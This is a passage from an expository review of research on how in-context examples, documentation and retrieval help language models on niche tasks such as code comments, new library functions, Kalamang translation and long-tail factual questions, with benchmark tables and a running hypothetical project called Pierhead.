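Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four. The lengths of the output and the reference are *c* and *r*, and the factor that contains them lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Ahmed and Devanbu used a smoothed version, in which a short comment can score above zero even if it shares no run of four words with the reference.

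BLEU-4 gives no extra weight to the words that matter most. Pierhead's maintainers would accept the reference wording, "fares: child tickets came out a penny short; watch", and would be just as happy with "were" instead of "came out". If punctuation is ignored, the version with "were" matches the reference in seven of its eight words, five of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and one of its five runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.5, and multiplying it by the length factor of 0.88 gives a score of 44 out of 100. An output that repeats the reference but ends in "safe" instead of "watch" scores 86, although it would release a change to fares without the required trial.

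The average also hides large differences between projects:

| Project | Ten examples from other projects | Ten from the same project | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPackage Android | 26.97 | 39.46 | +12.49 | below 0.01 |
| OrientDB | 20.11 | 22.34 | +2.23 | 0.17 |
| TensorFlow Probability | 20.52 | 22.74 | +2.22 | below 0.01 |
| Perceval | 26.95 | 28.82 | +1.87 | 0.04 |
| Airflow | 22.23 | 23.03 | +0.80 | 0.22 |
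| H2O-3 | 18.98 | 19.65 | +0.67 | 0.28 |
| JAIN SLEE | 18.91 | 19.29 | +0.38 | 0.08 |
| WildFly | 19.28 | 19.65 | +0.37 | 0.03 |

Without GeoPackage Android, the mean gain falls from 2.6 points to 1.2. Ahmed and Devanbu cite evidence that people tend to notice differences of more than two points, and only three of the eight projects gained that much. They count two projects' gains as statistically significant, presumably those with p-values below 0.01. WildFly's gain would also be significant at the common threshold of 0.05, but hardly anyone would notice a difference of 0.37 points.

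The spread suggests that some projects have more conventions to convey than others. Where developers write comments that any programmer might write, ten examples from other projects show the form equally well. GeoPackage Android was evidently different, because Codex did worse there than five older models trained for the task (which scored between 29.9 and 33.3) when given other projects' examples, but much better than all of them when given the project's own. A jump that large could come from a strong house style, or from comments that nearly repeat each other, in which case copying would explain much of it. Ahmed and Devanbu describe the dataset as deduplicated, but deduplication may not remove comments built on a shared template.

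Having an example at all mattered far more than where it came from. Codex averaged 2.96 with no examples and 6.22 with one. Ahmed and Devanbu explain that comments usually come before the code in Codex's training files, whereas the task required writing them after it. Later models follow plain instructions much better, so examples should help them less with understanding the task. Examples should help just as much with a project's own habits, because a plain instruction does not describe them.

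### Examples and surrounding code

A project can also supply the code around a function, which contains facts about the program but doesn't show what a good comment looks like. Makharev and Ivanov (2025), in *Code Summarization Beyond Function Level*, tested both examples and surrounding code on 806 functions from four Python projects. They set aside ten solved examples per project and used a dense retriever to supply up to 50 chunks of the project's code. The comparison is clearest for the smallest model, DeepSeek Coder with 1.3 billion weights. BERTScore in the table compares embeddings, so it gives some credit for synonyms.

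| Prompt | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 0.79 | 0.587 |
| With 12 code chunks | 3.10 | 0.562 |
| With 2 examples | 3.26 | 0.706 |
| With 2 examples and 12 code chunks | 9.70 | 0.699 |
| With 10 examples | 4.46 | 0.724 |

Makharev and Ivanov conclude that code chunks alone made no significant difference and that examples did. The models tended to explain too much without examples, and adding examples made their comments briefer. Once the small model had two examples, however, adding code chunks tripled its BLEU-4 score. Information about the program apparently helped only when the model also had examples of the sort of comment to write. Some of the chunks also contained comments on other functions, so they may have conveyed a little of the style.

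Combining examples with chunks worked less well for larger models. StarCoder2, with 15 billion weights, scored 7.10 on BLEU-4 with ten examples, but 2.70 when the prompt also contained 50 chunks. Llama 3, with eight billion weights, rose from 5.33 to 6.70 on BLEU-4, but its BERTScore fell from 0.728 to 0.624. Fifty chunks come to about 15,000 tokens, and ten short examples may have little influence on style in a prompt that long.

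### Web requests, from random to ideal examples

An older experiment on requests to web services separates what any example adds from what a similar one adds. In *API Pack*, Guo, Meza Soria and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million instructions, each paired with the code for the matching request. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a service or piece of software offers to other programs. The researchers trained CodeLlama, an open model with 13 billion weights, on 20,000 of these pairs, then varied the examples in its prompt.

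| Examples in the prompt | Familiar services, new instructions (% correct) | New services (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| Three at random | 38.6 | 41.4 |
| Three retrieved | 55.5 | 49.5 |
| Three retrieved, after a second model re-ranked five | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| Three retrieved, one of them replaced by the ideal example | 71.2 | 59.3 |

On new services, random examples added 32 points, and choosing examples by similarity added another 8. The 32-point gain is probably too high a measure of what the model learned from the examples, because it was trained on prompts with three examples and a prompt with none was unusual for it. The ideal example added another 10 points, so the retriever often failed to find the most useful case. The general-purpose re-ranker did not help.

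GPT-4, which had no such training, got 0.1 per cent of requests to new services right without examples and 44.3 per cent with three retrieved ones. That looks like a dramatic case of missing knowledge, but it depends on how Guo, Meza Soria and colleagues defined a correct answer. They did not run the requests, because they had removed personal data that many of them would need. Instead they counted a request as correct if its text was at least 90 per cent similar to the reference, by the ratio

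$$r=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* the total number in both texts. GPT-4 could not know every service's address, but it also could not know which of several working layouts the reference used. The examples supplied both, and a user would care much more about the address.

### Functions that a model has never seen

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by running the code. It also compares examples with several kinds of description, which the comment-writing experiments did not. Its tasks use libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other programs can call. A function's name and the inputs it accepts count as conventions here because the library's developers chose them and the task does not reveal them.

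The researchers compared the last release of 21 Python libraries before December 2023 with a recent release of each, and collected functions that were new or had changed in the inputs they accept. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote programs with a missing part and described what that part should do without naming the function. The researchers kept a task only if the model under test failed it in all three attempts with no information about the function. To remove tasks that were faulty or too hard, they also required GPT-5-mini to solve the task at least once in three attempts with full information.

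For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters, this left 1,670 tasks on 856 functions from 20 libraries. The selection guarantees a score near zero without help, so that score does not measure how often the model fails on new functions in general.

The researchers prepared four kinds of information about each function. The signature gives its name and inputs, with their types and default values. The examples, up to three per function, are short pieces of code that GPT-5-mini wrote from the official documentation to show the function in use. Unlike the retrieved examples discussed so far, they do not come from a group's past work. The behaviour description explains what the function does and how, usually in about 300 words of prose. The fourth kind is the function's source code.

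In the main experiment, the prompt contained information about only the right function, which amounts to oracle retrieval. In another experiment, the prompt contained the five closest texts a dense retriever found among all functions in the same field. The scores are the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Information | Supplied directly (%) | Retrieved (%) | Right function among the five texts (%) |
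|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | | |
| Behaviour description | 3.2 | 2.0 | 69.7 |
| Signature | 43.0 | 25.6 | 62.0 |
| Signature and description | 46.9 | 34.7 | 75.9 |
| Source code | 50.0 | 26.1 | 58.0 |
| Examples | 67.2 | 44.8 | 77.9 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.6 |
| All four | 71.4 | 51.0 | 77.4 |

Examples alone came within about four points of all the information combined. With descriptions alone, the model solved only 3.2 per cent of tasks, but this is weak evidence about whether models can learn from prose. A program can call a function only by its name, and the paper's sample description, which is abridged, explains the calculation without giving the name. Only 14 per cent of the model's answers from descriptions alone contained a call to the right function. With the name alone, it solved 20.4 per cent of tasks.

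A fairer comparison starts from the signature, which provides the name. Adding the description to it raised the score by 3.9 points, while adding examples raised it by 26.5. Examples reduced both wrong function choices and wrong inputs, and their advantage held for all six models that Liu, Peng and colleagues tested. On the 1,405 tasks common to those models, scores were 18 to 25 points higher with examples than with signatures.

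Even when given all four kinds of information, the main model solved only 44.4 per cent of the hard tasks, which require building a larger feature around the function. It solved 86.0 per cent of the easy tasks, which mostly need one direct call.

### New functions and changed ones

Signatures added little to examples when a function was new, but they added 10 points when an existing function had changed:

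| Type of function | Signature (%) | Examples (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (1,376 tasks) | 39.6 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Changed (294 tasks) | 58.8 | 61.2 | 71.4 |

An example of a new function shows its name, where to import it from and a typical set of inputs. The signature mostly repeats this. When a function has changed, the model may have learned the old version, and an example may not show what changed. One function in the benchmark, from an image-generation library, had gained an option that sets the output format, and the task required the non-default format. Code runs without the option, so a correct example might omit it, but the signature lists every option.

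An example shows one choice that the group made but not the other choices available, which limits the claim that examples show a practice more fully than descriptions do. If Pierhead introduced a fourth release word for changes that need legal review, two retrieved entries would probably not contain it, but a one-line list of permitted words would. Older entries could also mislead the model, since they were correct under the earlier rule.

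### The cost of having to search

When the model depended on search, its score with all four kinds of information fell from 71.4 to 51.0 per cent. The most obvious cause is that the retriever failed to find the function on 22.6 per cent of tasks, and the model solved only 1.9 per cent of those. By a simple calculation from the paper's figures, these misses account for about 13 of the 20 lost points.

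The other seven points come from tasks where the retriever found the function. On these, the model solved 65.3 per cent with the retrieved texts and 74.7 per cent with the full information supplied directly. To compare the kinds of information fairly, Liu, Peng and colleagues looked at 960 tasks on which the search had succeeded under four conditions. Retrieval still lowered the score by 6.4 points with all four kinds of information and by 6.6 with signatures and examples.

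The search counted as successful if at least one of the five texts concerned the right function. The retriever worked with pieces of at most 512 words, so the model might receive a function's description without its examples. The other texts usually concerned different functions in the same field, which could lead the model to make a wrong call. The experiment does not show how much each problem contributed, but together they mean that how often a retriever finds the right item overstates how much help the model receives.

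The table also shows that adding descriptions to signatures raised the score by 3.9 points when the researchers supplied the information directly, but by 9.1 when the model relied on search. With descriptions, the right function appeared among the five retrieved texts in 75.9 per cent of tasks, up from 62.0. A description probably shares more vocabulary with the task than a bare list of inputs does, so it helps the retriever even when the answering model gets little from it. This suggests that attaching a short explanation to each example in a store of past work could improve the search, whether or not the explanation goes into the prompt.

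### What training on other functions changed

Liu, Peng and colleagues also asked whether training could make up for missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the main model on tasks for 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks for 178 other functions. They used ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model on tasks without documentation, and RAFT, which usually included the right function's documentation along with that of two unrelated functions.

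| Model | No information (% solved) | All four kinds of information (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| RAFT | 1.7 | 85.3 |

Training on some functions helped the model use information about others, though it did not teach the model about them. The clearest change was that the model almost stopped writing its own code for things the library already provides. Before training, it did this on 24 of the 348 tasks even with the documentation in its prompt, and afterwards it did so on one. The benchmark counts such answers as failures even if the code works.

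Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 11.5 points, although its training prompts contained no documentation. The model cannot have learned directly from those prompts how to read documentation, so it probably learned the benchmark's convention of finding the library's function and calling it. RAFT did slightly better and fixed more errors in the surrounding code, 24 of 37 compared with 16 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods also made some correct answers wrong, 17 with ordinary fine-tuning and 20 with RAFT.

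Three methods that insert specific knowledge by editing a model's weights did not significantly improve its performance on these functions. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on the same functions that the new tasks used. After much longer training, it solved 97.4 per cent of the tasks it had trained on but only 19.5 per cent of the new tasks without documentation, so it had mostly memorised particular solutions. Without this training, the model solved 65.6 per cent of the new tasks when its prompt included documentation.

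### Grammar books and their example sentences

Researchers have made a similar comparison outside software, in translation into a little-documented language. Kalamang, a Papuan language, has a 500-page grammar book and a dictionary but hardly appears in training text. Earlier work had obtained translations by putting the whole book into a model's prompt, which suggested that the model had learned from the linguist's explanations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and tested each part with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that can fit the entire book in its prompt.

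Their measure, chrF++, resembles BLEU but counts shared runs of characters as well as words. It suits languages whose word endings change, because it gives partial credit for nearly correct words.

| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
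| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Five retrieved sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The examples worked as well as the whole book for translation into English and gave most of the book's benefit for translation into Kalamang. Retrieved sentences worked even better for translation into Kalamang, at less than a hundredth of the book's length. Aycock and colleagues found a similar pattern for Guarani, where the examples beat the whole book by three to four points. The model was already fairly good at Nepali, and no part of the book made much difference for that language.

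Aycock and colleagues found that the scores closely followed the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that occurred somewhere in the prompt. This also accounted for the whole book's 3.6-point lead in translation into Kalamang. On that reading, the example sentences served mainly as a dictionary, and what they showed about how Kalamang speakers build a sentence may have mattered little. The results therefore support examples over descriptions less strongly than they first appear to.

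A later experiment makes it unlikely that vocabulary is the whole explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights to translate using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, rewarding it for outputs close to the reference translation. They then repeated the training, leaving out one kind of help each time. For translation into Kalamang, which was not among the training languages, the score on a scale of 0 to 100 fell by 1.5 points without grammar passages, 7.3 without example sentences and 8.4 without the dictionary.

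The prompt still included the dictionary when the sentences were removed, so the sentences must have contributed something besides the meanings of listed words. They may have shown word order and endings, or supplied words that the dictionary search had missed. For two varieties of Romansh that had been in the training data, removing the sentences lowered the score by only one point. This fits the view that examples matter most when the model is unfamiliar with the practice.

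These results don't prove that written rules are useless to a model. The Kalamang grammar is a linguist's analysis, not a guide to translation. In Šnajdr and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained only two grammar passages, chosen by a text-matching search, and these may have described the wrong rule. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites earlier work in which finding the right rule was a bottleneck and models also struggled with complex rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) removes the search problem by giving models the complete grammar of an invented language, but accuracy still fell markedly as the grammar and the sentences grew longer.

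However, Šnajdr and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models learned something about constructed languages from grammatical descriptions, though they generalised poorly to complex constructions. Most of the models in these experiments were small or date from 2024, and stronger models tend to be better at tasks like applying a long list of rules. The advantage of examples over explanations could therefore be smaller today.

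Aycock and colleagues also found that the form of a description matters. They replaced the book's explanations with a standard list of the language's features, such as its usual word order, and kept the examples. This combination gave the best results at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, beating examples alone by up to three percentage points. It also gave the best results at labelling the meaningful parts of words, by less than a point. On the labelling task, explanations without examples got 21.0 per cent of parts correct, compared with 45.4 per cent for examples alone. A compact list of rules seems to work best as a supplement to examples, much as signatures did for changed functions.

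### Closeness to the reference, or usefulness?

Most of these gains could overstate how useful the examples were. Putting a project's own comments in the prompt makes the output sound more like that project, which raises any measure of overlap with the project's comments even if the output is no more accurate. Farjana and colleagues find that most studies of prompted code summaries rely on such measures, which may not show whether the meaning is right. Ahmed and Devanbu, Makharev and Ivanov, and both groups of translation researchers scored their outputs automatically against references. Aycock and colleagues explain that they could not feasibly recruit proficient Kalamang speakers.

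Only NovelAPIBench checks answers by running them. The completed program must run without an error and call the intended function. For most tasks, the call must also match the one in the reference solution, either in the result it returns or in the inputs it uses. In 13 per cent of the tasks that reached this stage, the comparison could confirm only that the program had used the function. The benchmark does not compare the program's final output with a correct one, so an answer can pass and still produce the wrong output. It can also reject a valid use of the function that differs from the reference solution.

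Scoring answers by running the code does not rule out an advantage for examples that resemble the reference solutions either. GPT-5-mini had the examples when it wrote the tasks, so the reference solutions tended to look like them. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested the effect of this by generating new examples that had not been used to write the tasks. With these, the score for examples alone fell from 67.8 to 61.0 per cent, and the lead over signatures shrank from 23.4 points to 16.5. About three-tenths of the original lead therefore depended on the particular examples. For changed functions, the new examples scored 8 points below signatures, whereas the original examples had scored slightly above them.

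Examples still have a substantial advantage on new functions under a test that ignores wording. There is no equally good evidence for written conventions such as comment style. Part of the difficulty is defining success, because resemblance to the group's past work is part of what the group wants. A Pierhead description in the wrong format fails even if it is entirely true, so a measure that ignored form altogether would be as misleading as BLEU-4.

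A better test would score the parts of an output separately. For Pierhead, a program could check the format and compare the release word with the one the maintainers chose. A maintainer would judge only whether the line describes the right fault. Running the test once with examples from Pierhead and once with examples from another ticketing project would show whether Pierhead's own examples improve the model's decisions or only its phrasing.

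## The case that retrieval supplies facts the model lacks

Suppose a Pierhead developer raises the time limit for a component called Kestrel from ten seconds to thirty. A model that has picked up the format and the money rule from past entries could still end its description in "safe", because the change doesn't show that Kestrel charges passengers' cards. One sentence from the project's documentation would correct the mistake. According to the second main account of why general models fail at niche tasks, most failures are like this one: the model lacks a fact that was rare in its training text or missing from it, and retrieving a passage that states the fact would fix the problem.

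Researchers use "long-tail" to describe facts that appear only a few times in a model's training data. If retrieval helps by supplying facts the model lacks, retrieved passages should help more as facts get rarer and add little when the model can already answer without them. Most tests of this use short factual questions, which depend very little on a community's conventions.

### Popular and obscure subjects

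In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used templates to turn facts from Wikidata into about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film. Wikidata is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. The researchers used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article to estimate how often the web discusses that subject. Page views are much easier to collect than counts of mentions in training text, and are available even when a model's owner keeps the training text secret.

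The researchers first tested ten models without retrieval. Accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost all of the 16 relationship types. GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of all the questions correctly, but only 19 per cent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Size made little difference on those 4,000, where models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15 and 16 per cent. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's nationality can sometimes be guessed from their name.

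They then added one Wikipedia paragraph to each prompt. With Contriever, a dense retriever, GPT-3's accuracy rose by seven points, which was the net result of a larger gain and a substantial loss:

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph | Share of questions (%) | Paragraph contained the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24 | 83 |
| Wrong | Right | 17 | 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 14 |
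| Wrong | Wrong | 49 | 11 |

The gains came mostly from questions about less popular subjects. On popular ones, GPT-3 did as well or better without the retrieved paragraph, because it had usually learned the answer in training and a badly chosen paragraph could lead it to a wrong one.

### Retrieving only below a threshold

Mallen and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule. The system retrieves a passage only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold, and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. They chose a separate threshold for each relationship type, using questions set aside for the purpose. An invented set of 400 questions about film directors, 100 in each popularity band, shows the calculation:

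| Monthly page views of the film | Right from memory | Right with a passage | Total right if the system retrieves for this band and those above it in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10 | 45 | 205 |
| 100 to 999 | 25 | 50 | 230 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 50 | 55 | 235 |
| 10,000 or more | 85 | 70 | 220 |

Without retrieval, the model gets 170 right. The best threshold is 10,000 views, so the system would retrieve for a film with 400 views and rely on memory for one with 40,000. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would lose five correct answers but avoid 100 searches.

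In the real experiment, the best version of the rule scored 46.5 per cent with GPT-3, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. This version combined Contriever with a technique in which GPT-3 writes its own background paragraph. Choosing correctly between GPT-3's memory and Contriever's paragraph on every question would have scored 51 per cent, the sum of the first three rows in the earlier table. Small models gained little from the rule because they could answer so few questions from memory that they needed a passage almost every time.

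Page views are a crude guide to what a model remembers because they measure interest in a subject, not in a particular fact about it. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) instead counted how often Wikipedia mentions a subject together with the relationship in question. Accuracy rose consistently with this count but not with page views. Large models could often recall a commonly stated relationship even when the subject was obscure.

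BM25 found a passage containing the answer for fewer than 60 per cent of questions about rarely stated facts on well-known subjects, because many passages mention the subject but few state the fact. An unusual fact about fares would be similarly hard to find in Pierhead's documentation, since nearly every page mentions fares.

*On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaces popularity with a score computed from the model itself. The score is higher when the model's confidence doesn't match the quality of its answer, when the words are rare, and when training on the question would change the weights differently than training on typical questions would. Retrieving only for high-scoring questions made six systems two to seven times as fast on Natural Questions, with slightly better answers. But the score requires a reference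 answer and access to the weights, so it can't be computed for a new question put to a black-box model.

A popularity threshold is also hard to apply to a niche task. Kestrel has no Wikipedia article, so the threshold would send every question about Pierhead to the retriever. Retrieval is needed for a question about the change to Kestrel's time limit, but not for one about a change that any programmer would understand.

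### Counting documents in the training text

Models may recall popular facts better only because questions about obscure ones are harder. To address this, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The count is approximate, since only 60 per cent of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained anything relevant.

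BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those that had about 10,000. But on Natural Questions, people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare questions are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having relevant documents in the training text causes higher accuracy. They selected questions from every frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to them (about 30 per cent of the training text) and retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the original model had also done badly on those.

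Retrieval largely closed the accuracy gap between rare and common facts. With three paragraphs chosen by BM25, GPT-Neo models improved on facts of every frequency, and most on rare ones. Unlike GPT-3 in the other experiment, they did not lose accuracy on common facts, probably because they answered fewer questions correctly without retrieval, so a bad paragraph had fewer right answers to change. When the researchers supplied the right paragraph, the models were most accurate on the rarest facts, as people had been.

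Extending BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that a model without retrieval would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> weights, several million times as many as BLOOM has, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Newer models make that forecast look far too pessimistic. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models without retrieval on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Each question has two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August for Mother Teresa's birthday. The three strongest models gave both answers only about half the time, but they gave neither, or added a wrong one, on only 2 to 3 per cent of questions. A model with two billion weights did so on 81 per cent.

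Those questions are easier than their origin suggests. Mother Teresa is well known, and the researchers kept a question only if independent public sources confirmed both answers. That rule would have excluded a fact stated on only one page of a project's documentation, such as Kestrel's purpose.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot reach

A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish between storing a fact and knowing it. Their main storage test gives the model a Wikipedia text that stops just before the answer and asks it to continue. A second version ends the same text with a question. To test knowledge, they ask four questions without the text, two in each direction. One direction might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other which band first played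 at the Boardwalk club. If *g*(*q*) is the share of correct answers to question *q* over eight attempts, leaving out answers too vague to mark, the definitions for a fact *f* are

$$\text{stored: } g(q)>\tfrac12\ \text{for some } q\in E_f\qquad\qquad \text{known: } g(q)>\tfrac12\ \text{for all } q\in Q_f$$

where *E<sub>f</sub>* contains the two storage tests and *Q<sub>f</sub>* the four questions.

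The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts tested. Yet they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of the facts when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

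The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. All the facts also come from Wikipedia, which model developers are especially likely to include in training. Even so, the results suggest that a retrieved passage about a public fact may help the model recall something it learned in training, much as the truncated Wikipedia text does.

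### A formula for memory and retrieval

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, tested this possibility with models whose training text they controlled. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models access to separate stores of different sizes, from which the same retriever supplied five passages for each question. The nine sets of questions covered facts, science and everyday reasoning.

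Their main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer. They took the average probability that the model gives each character of the answer, as a geometric mean, and inverted it, so that lower is better. They describe the result by

$$L=L_0+A\,n^{-\alpha}+B\,d^{-\beta}-C\,n^{-\delta}\left(\frac{d}{10\,n}\right)^{-\zeta}\log(1+\eta\,r)$$

The model has *n* billion weights and was trained on *d* billion tokens, and the store contains *r* billion tokens. The first three terms describe a model without retrieval. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the level that a larger model or more training could not improve on. *A* describes how much a small model adds to that level, and *α* describes how fast this excess shrinks as the model grows. *B* and *β* do the same for the amount of training text.

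The last term is the gain from retrieval, and *C* sets its scale. If *δ* is positive, smaller models benefit more. If *ζ* is positive, models trained on fewer tokens per weight benefit more, with ten tokens per weight as the reference point. The logarithm means each addition to the store helps less than the last, and *η* controls how early the benefit appears.

For Natural Questions, the fitted values are 0.604 for *δ* and 0.258 for *ζ*. A model a tenth of the size, with the same training text per weight, would therefore gain about four times as much from retrieval (10<sup>0.604</sup>). Cutting the training text per weight to a tenth would multiply the gain by 1.8. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine question sets. The other two test everyday knowledge and reasoning, where looking up a fact is less likely to help.

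The formula had an average error of 6.3 per cent when predicting results for combinations of model and training that it had not been fitted to. It is less informative about very small stores, because *η* always reached the upper limit the researchers set.

In the median case, a store with one token per model weight provided 91 per cent of the largest gain measured, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. Singh and colleagues filled their stores with random samples of web text, so this result is not a guide to how large a niche store should be. Pierhead's documentation might run to a few hundred pages, and its value depends on whether one of them explains Kestrel.

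One comparison used retrieval stores that contained only text the model had already seen in training. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, these stores gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain from stores of unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero with more training.

Retrieval evidently also helps a model use facts it has only partly learned, so a gain from retrieved passages does not show that the model lacked those facts. However, the comparison probably understates the value of new information for a niche task, because unseen web pages repeat many facts from the training pages, whereas training on public text would never teach a model what Kestrel does.

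### Better odds and better answers

The finding that small models gain more applies to perplexity. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to accuracy on the six multiple-choice sets, both exponents were negative on all six, meaning larger and more heavily trained models gained more.

The two measures can disagree because perplexity considers only the correct answer, whereas accuracy depends on whether that answer beats the alternatives. An invented question with two options, each a single character long, illustrates this:

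| Model | Passage in the prompt | Probability of right answer | Probability of wrong answer | Perplexity of right answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 0.001 | 0.004 | 1,000 | Wrong |
| Small | Yes | 0.010 | 0.030 | 100 | Wrong |
| Large | No | 0.10 | 0.12 | 10 | Wrong |
| Large | Yes | 0.15 | 0.10 | 6.7 | Right |

The passage makes the right answer ten times as probable for the small model, but it also makes the wrong answer more probable, perhaps because both options use words from the passage. The large model's perplexity improves far less, but its choice changes. Singh and colleagues already saw this reversal when they compared the options' probabilities, before counting which option the model chose. The reversal may occur because larger models are better at working out which option a passage supports.

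This result may not extend to open questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, barely varied in these experiments, so the researchers could not fit the formula to it. Smaller models generally gained more accuracy from retrieval in the tests by Mallen and colleagues and by Maekawa and colleagues, where the answer was often a name that the model could copy from the passage.

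### Recent facts and new terms

A strong model's dependence on retrieval is clearest for facts that appeared around or after the end of its training text. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate tests of such facts automatically. A language model turns Wikipedia sentences that cite a source into questions, and the cited web pages serve as the collection to be searched. Articles about 2024 and 2025 yielded 1,000 questions, a fifth of them with a deliberately false premise. Student volunteers judged 94.5 per cent of a sample to be sound.

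The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions without a false premise, grouped by the year of the source. The models' training text ended between December 2023 and September 2024.

| Model | 2024 sources, from memory | 2024 sources, with retrieval | 2025 sources, from memory | 2025 sources, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.4 | 81.4 | 30.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.0 | 80.1 | 24.1 | 82.4 |
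| GPT-5 mini | 16.1 | 77.6 | 10.4 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 73.6 | 10.1 | 73.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 71.9 | 5.1 | 71.9 |

On 2024 sources, retrieval reduced the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout from 38 points to under 10. It raised GPT-5's score more on 2025 sources (53 points) than on 2024 sources (33 points), as expected if retrieval supplies facts the model lacks. GPT-5 could answer some questions from 2025 sources without retrieval, presumably because new pages often report older facts.

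Models released since then have later training text and would answer more of these questions correctly, but they still lack facts about anything that happened after their own training ended. They can also lack new vocabulary. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on newly added dictionary entries such as "tall relative", meaning an influential patron. Accuracy was more than 20 per cent lower when a model did not understand the term, and models with later training text had learned only some of the new terms. A niche group's own vocabulary may never reach the training text, and in NovelAPIBench, models could do little with new software functions without the right names.

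### When passages do harm

A misleading passage can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. When Maekawa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 where George H. W. Bush had studied, it correctly answered Yale. BM25 then retrieved a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, and the model answered Texas A&M instead.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) calls passages like this distracting: they are related to the question but irrelevant to its answer, and may mislead the model. Similarity search tends to return them because a passage about the right subject scores well even if it lacks the answer. A passage may mislead one model and not another.

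By a rough estimate from Mallen and colleagues' figures, GPT-3 kept about 93 per cent of the answers it had got right from memory when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, but only about a third when it did not.

Newer models are much harder to mislead. Do and colleagues made a similar comparison, again for questions that each model had answered correctly from memory, and leaving out those with a false premise:

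| Model | Still right when the search found all the source pages (%) | Still right when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7 | 68.2 |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are trained to reason before they answer, which may help them notice that a passage is irrelevant. The comparison with GPT-3 is inexact, because the two newer models received five documents instead of one paragraph, and a search could count as a failure even if another page contained the answer. Some of the losses could also be due to chance, because each model answered only once.

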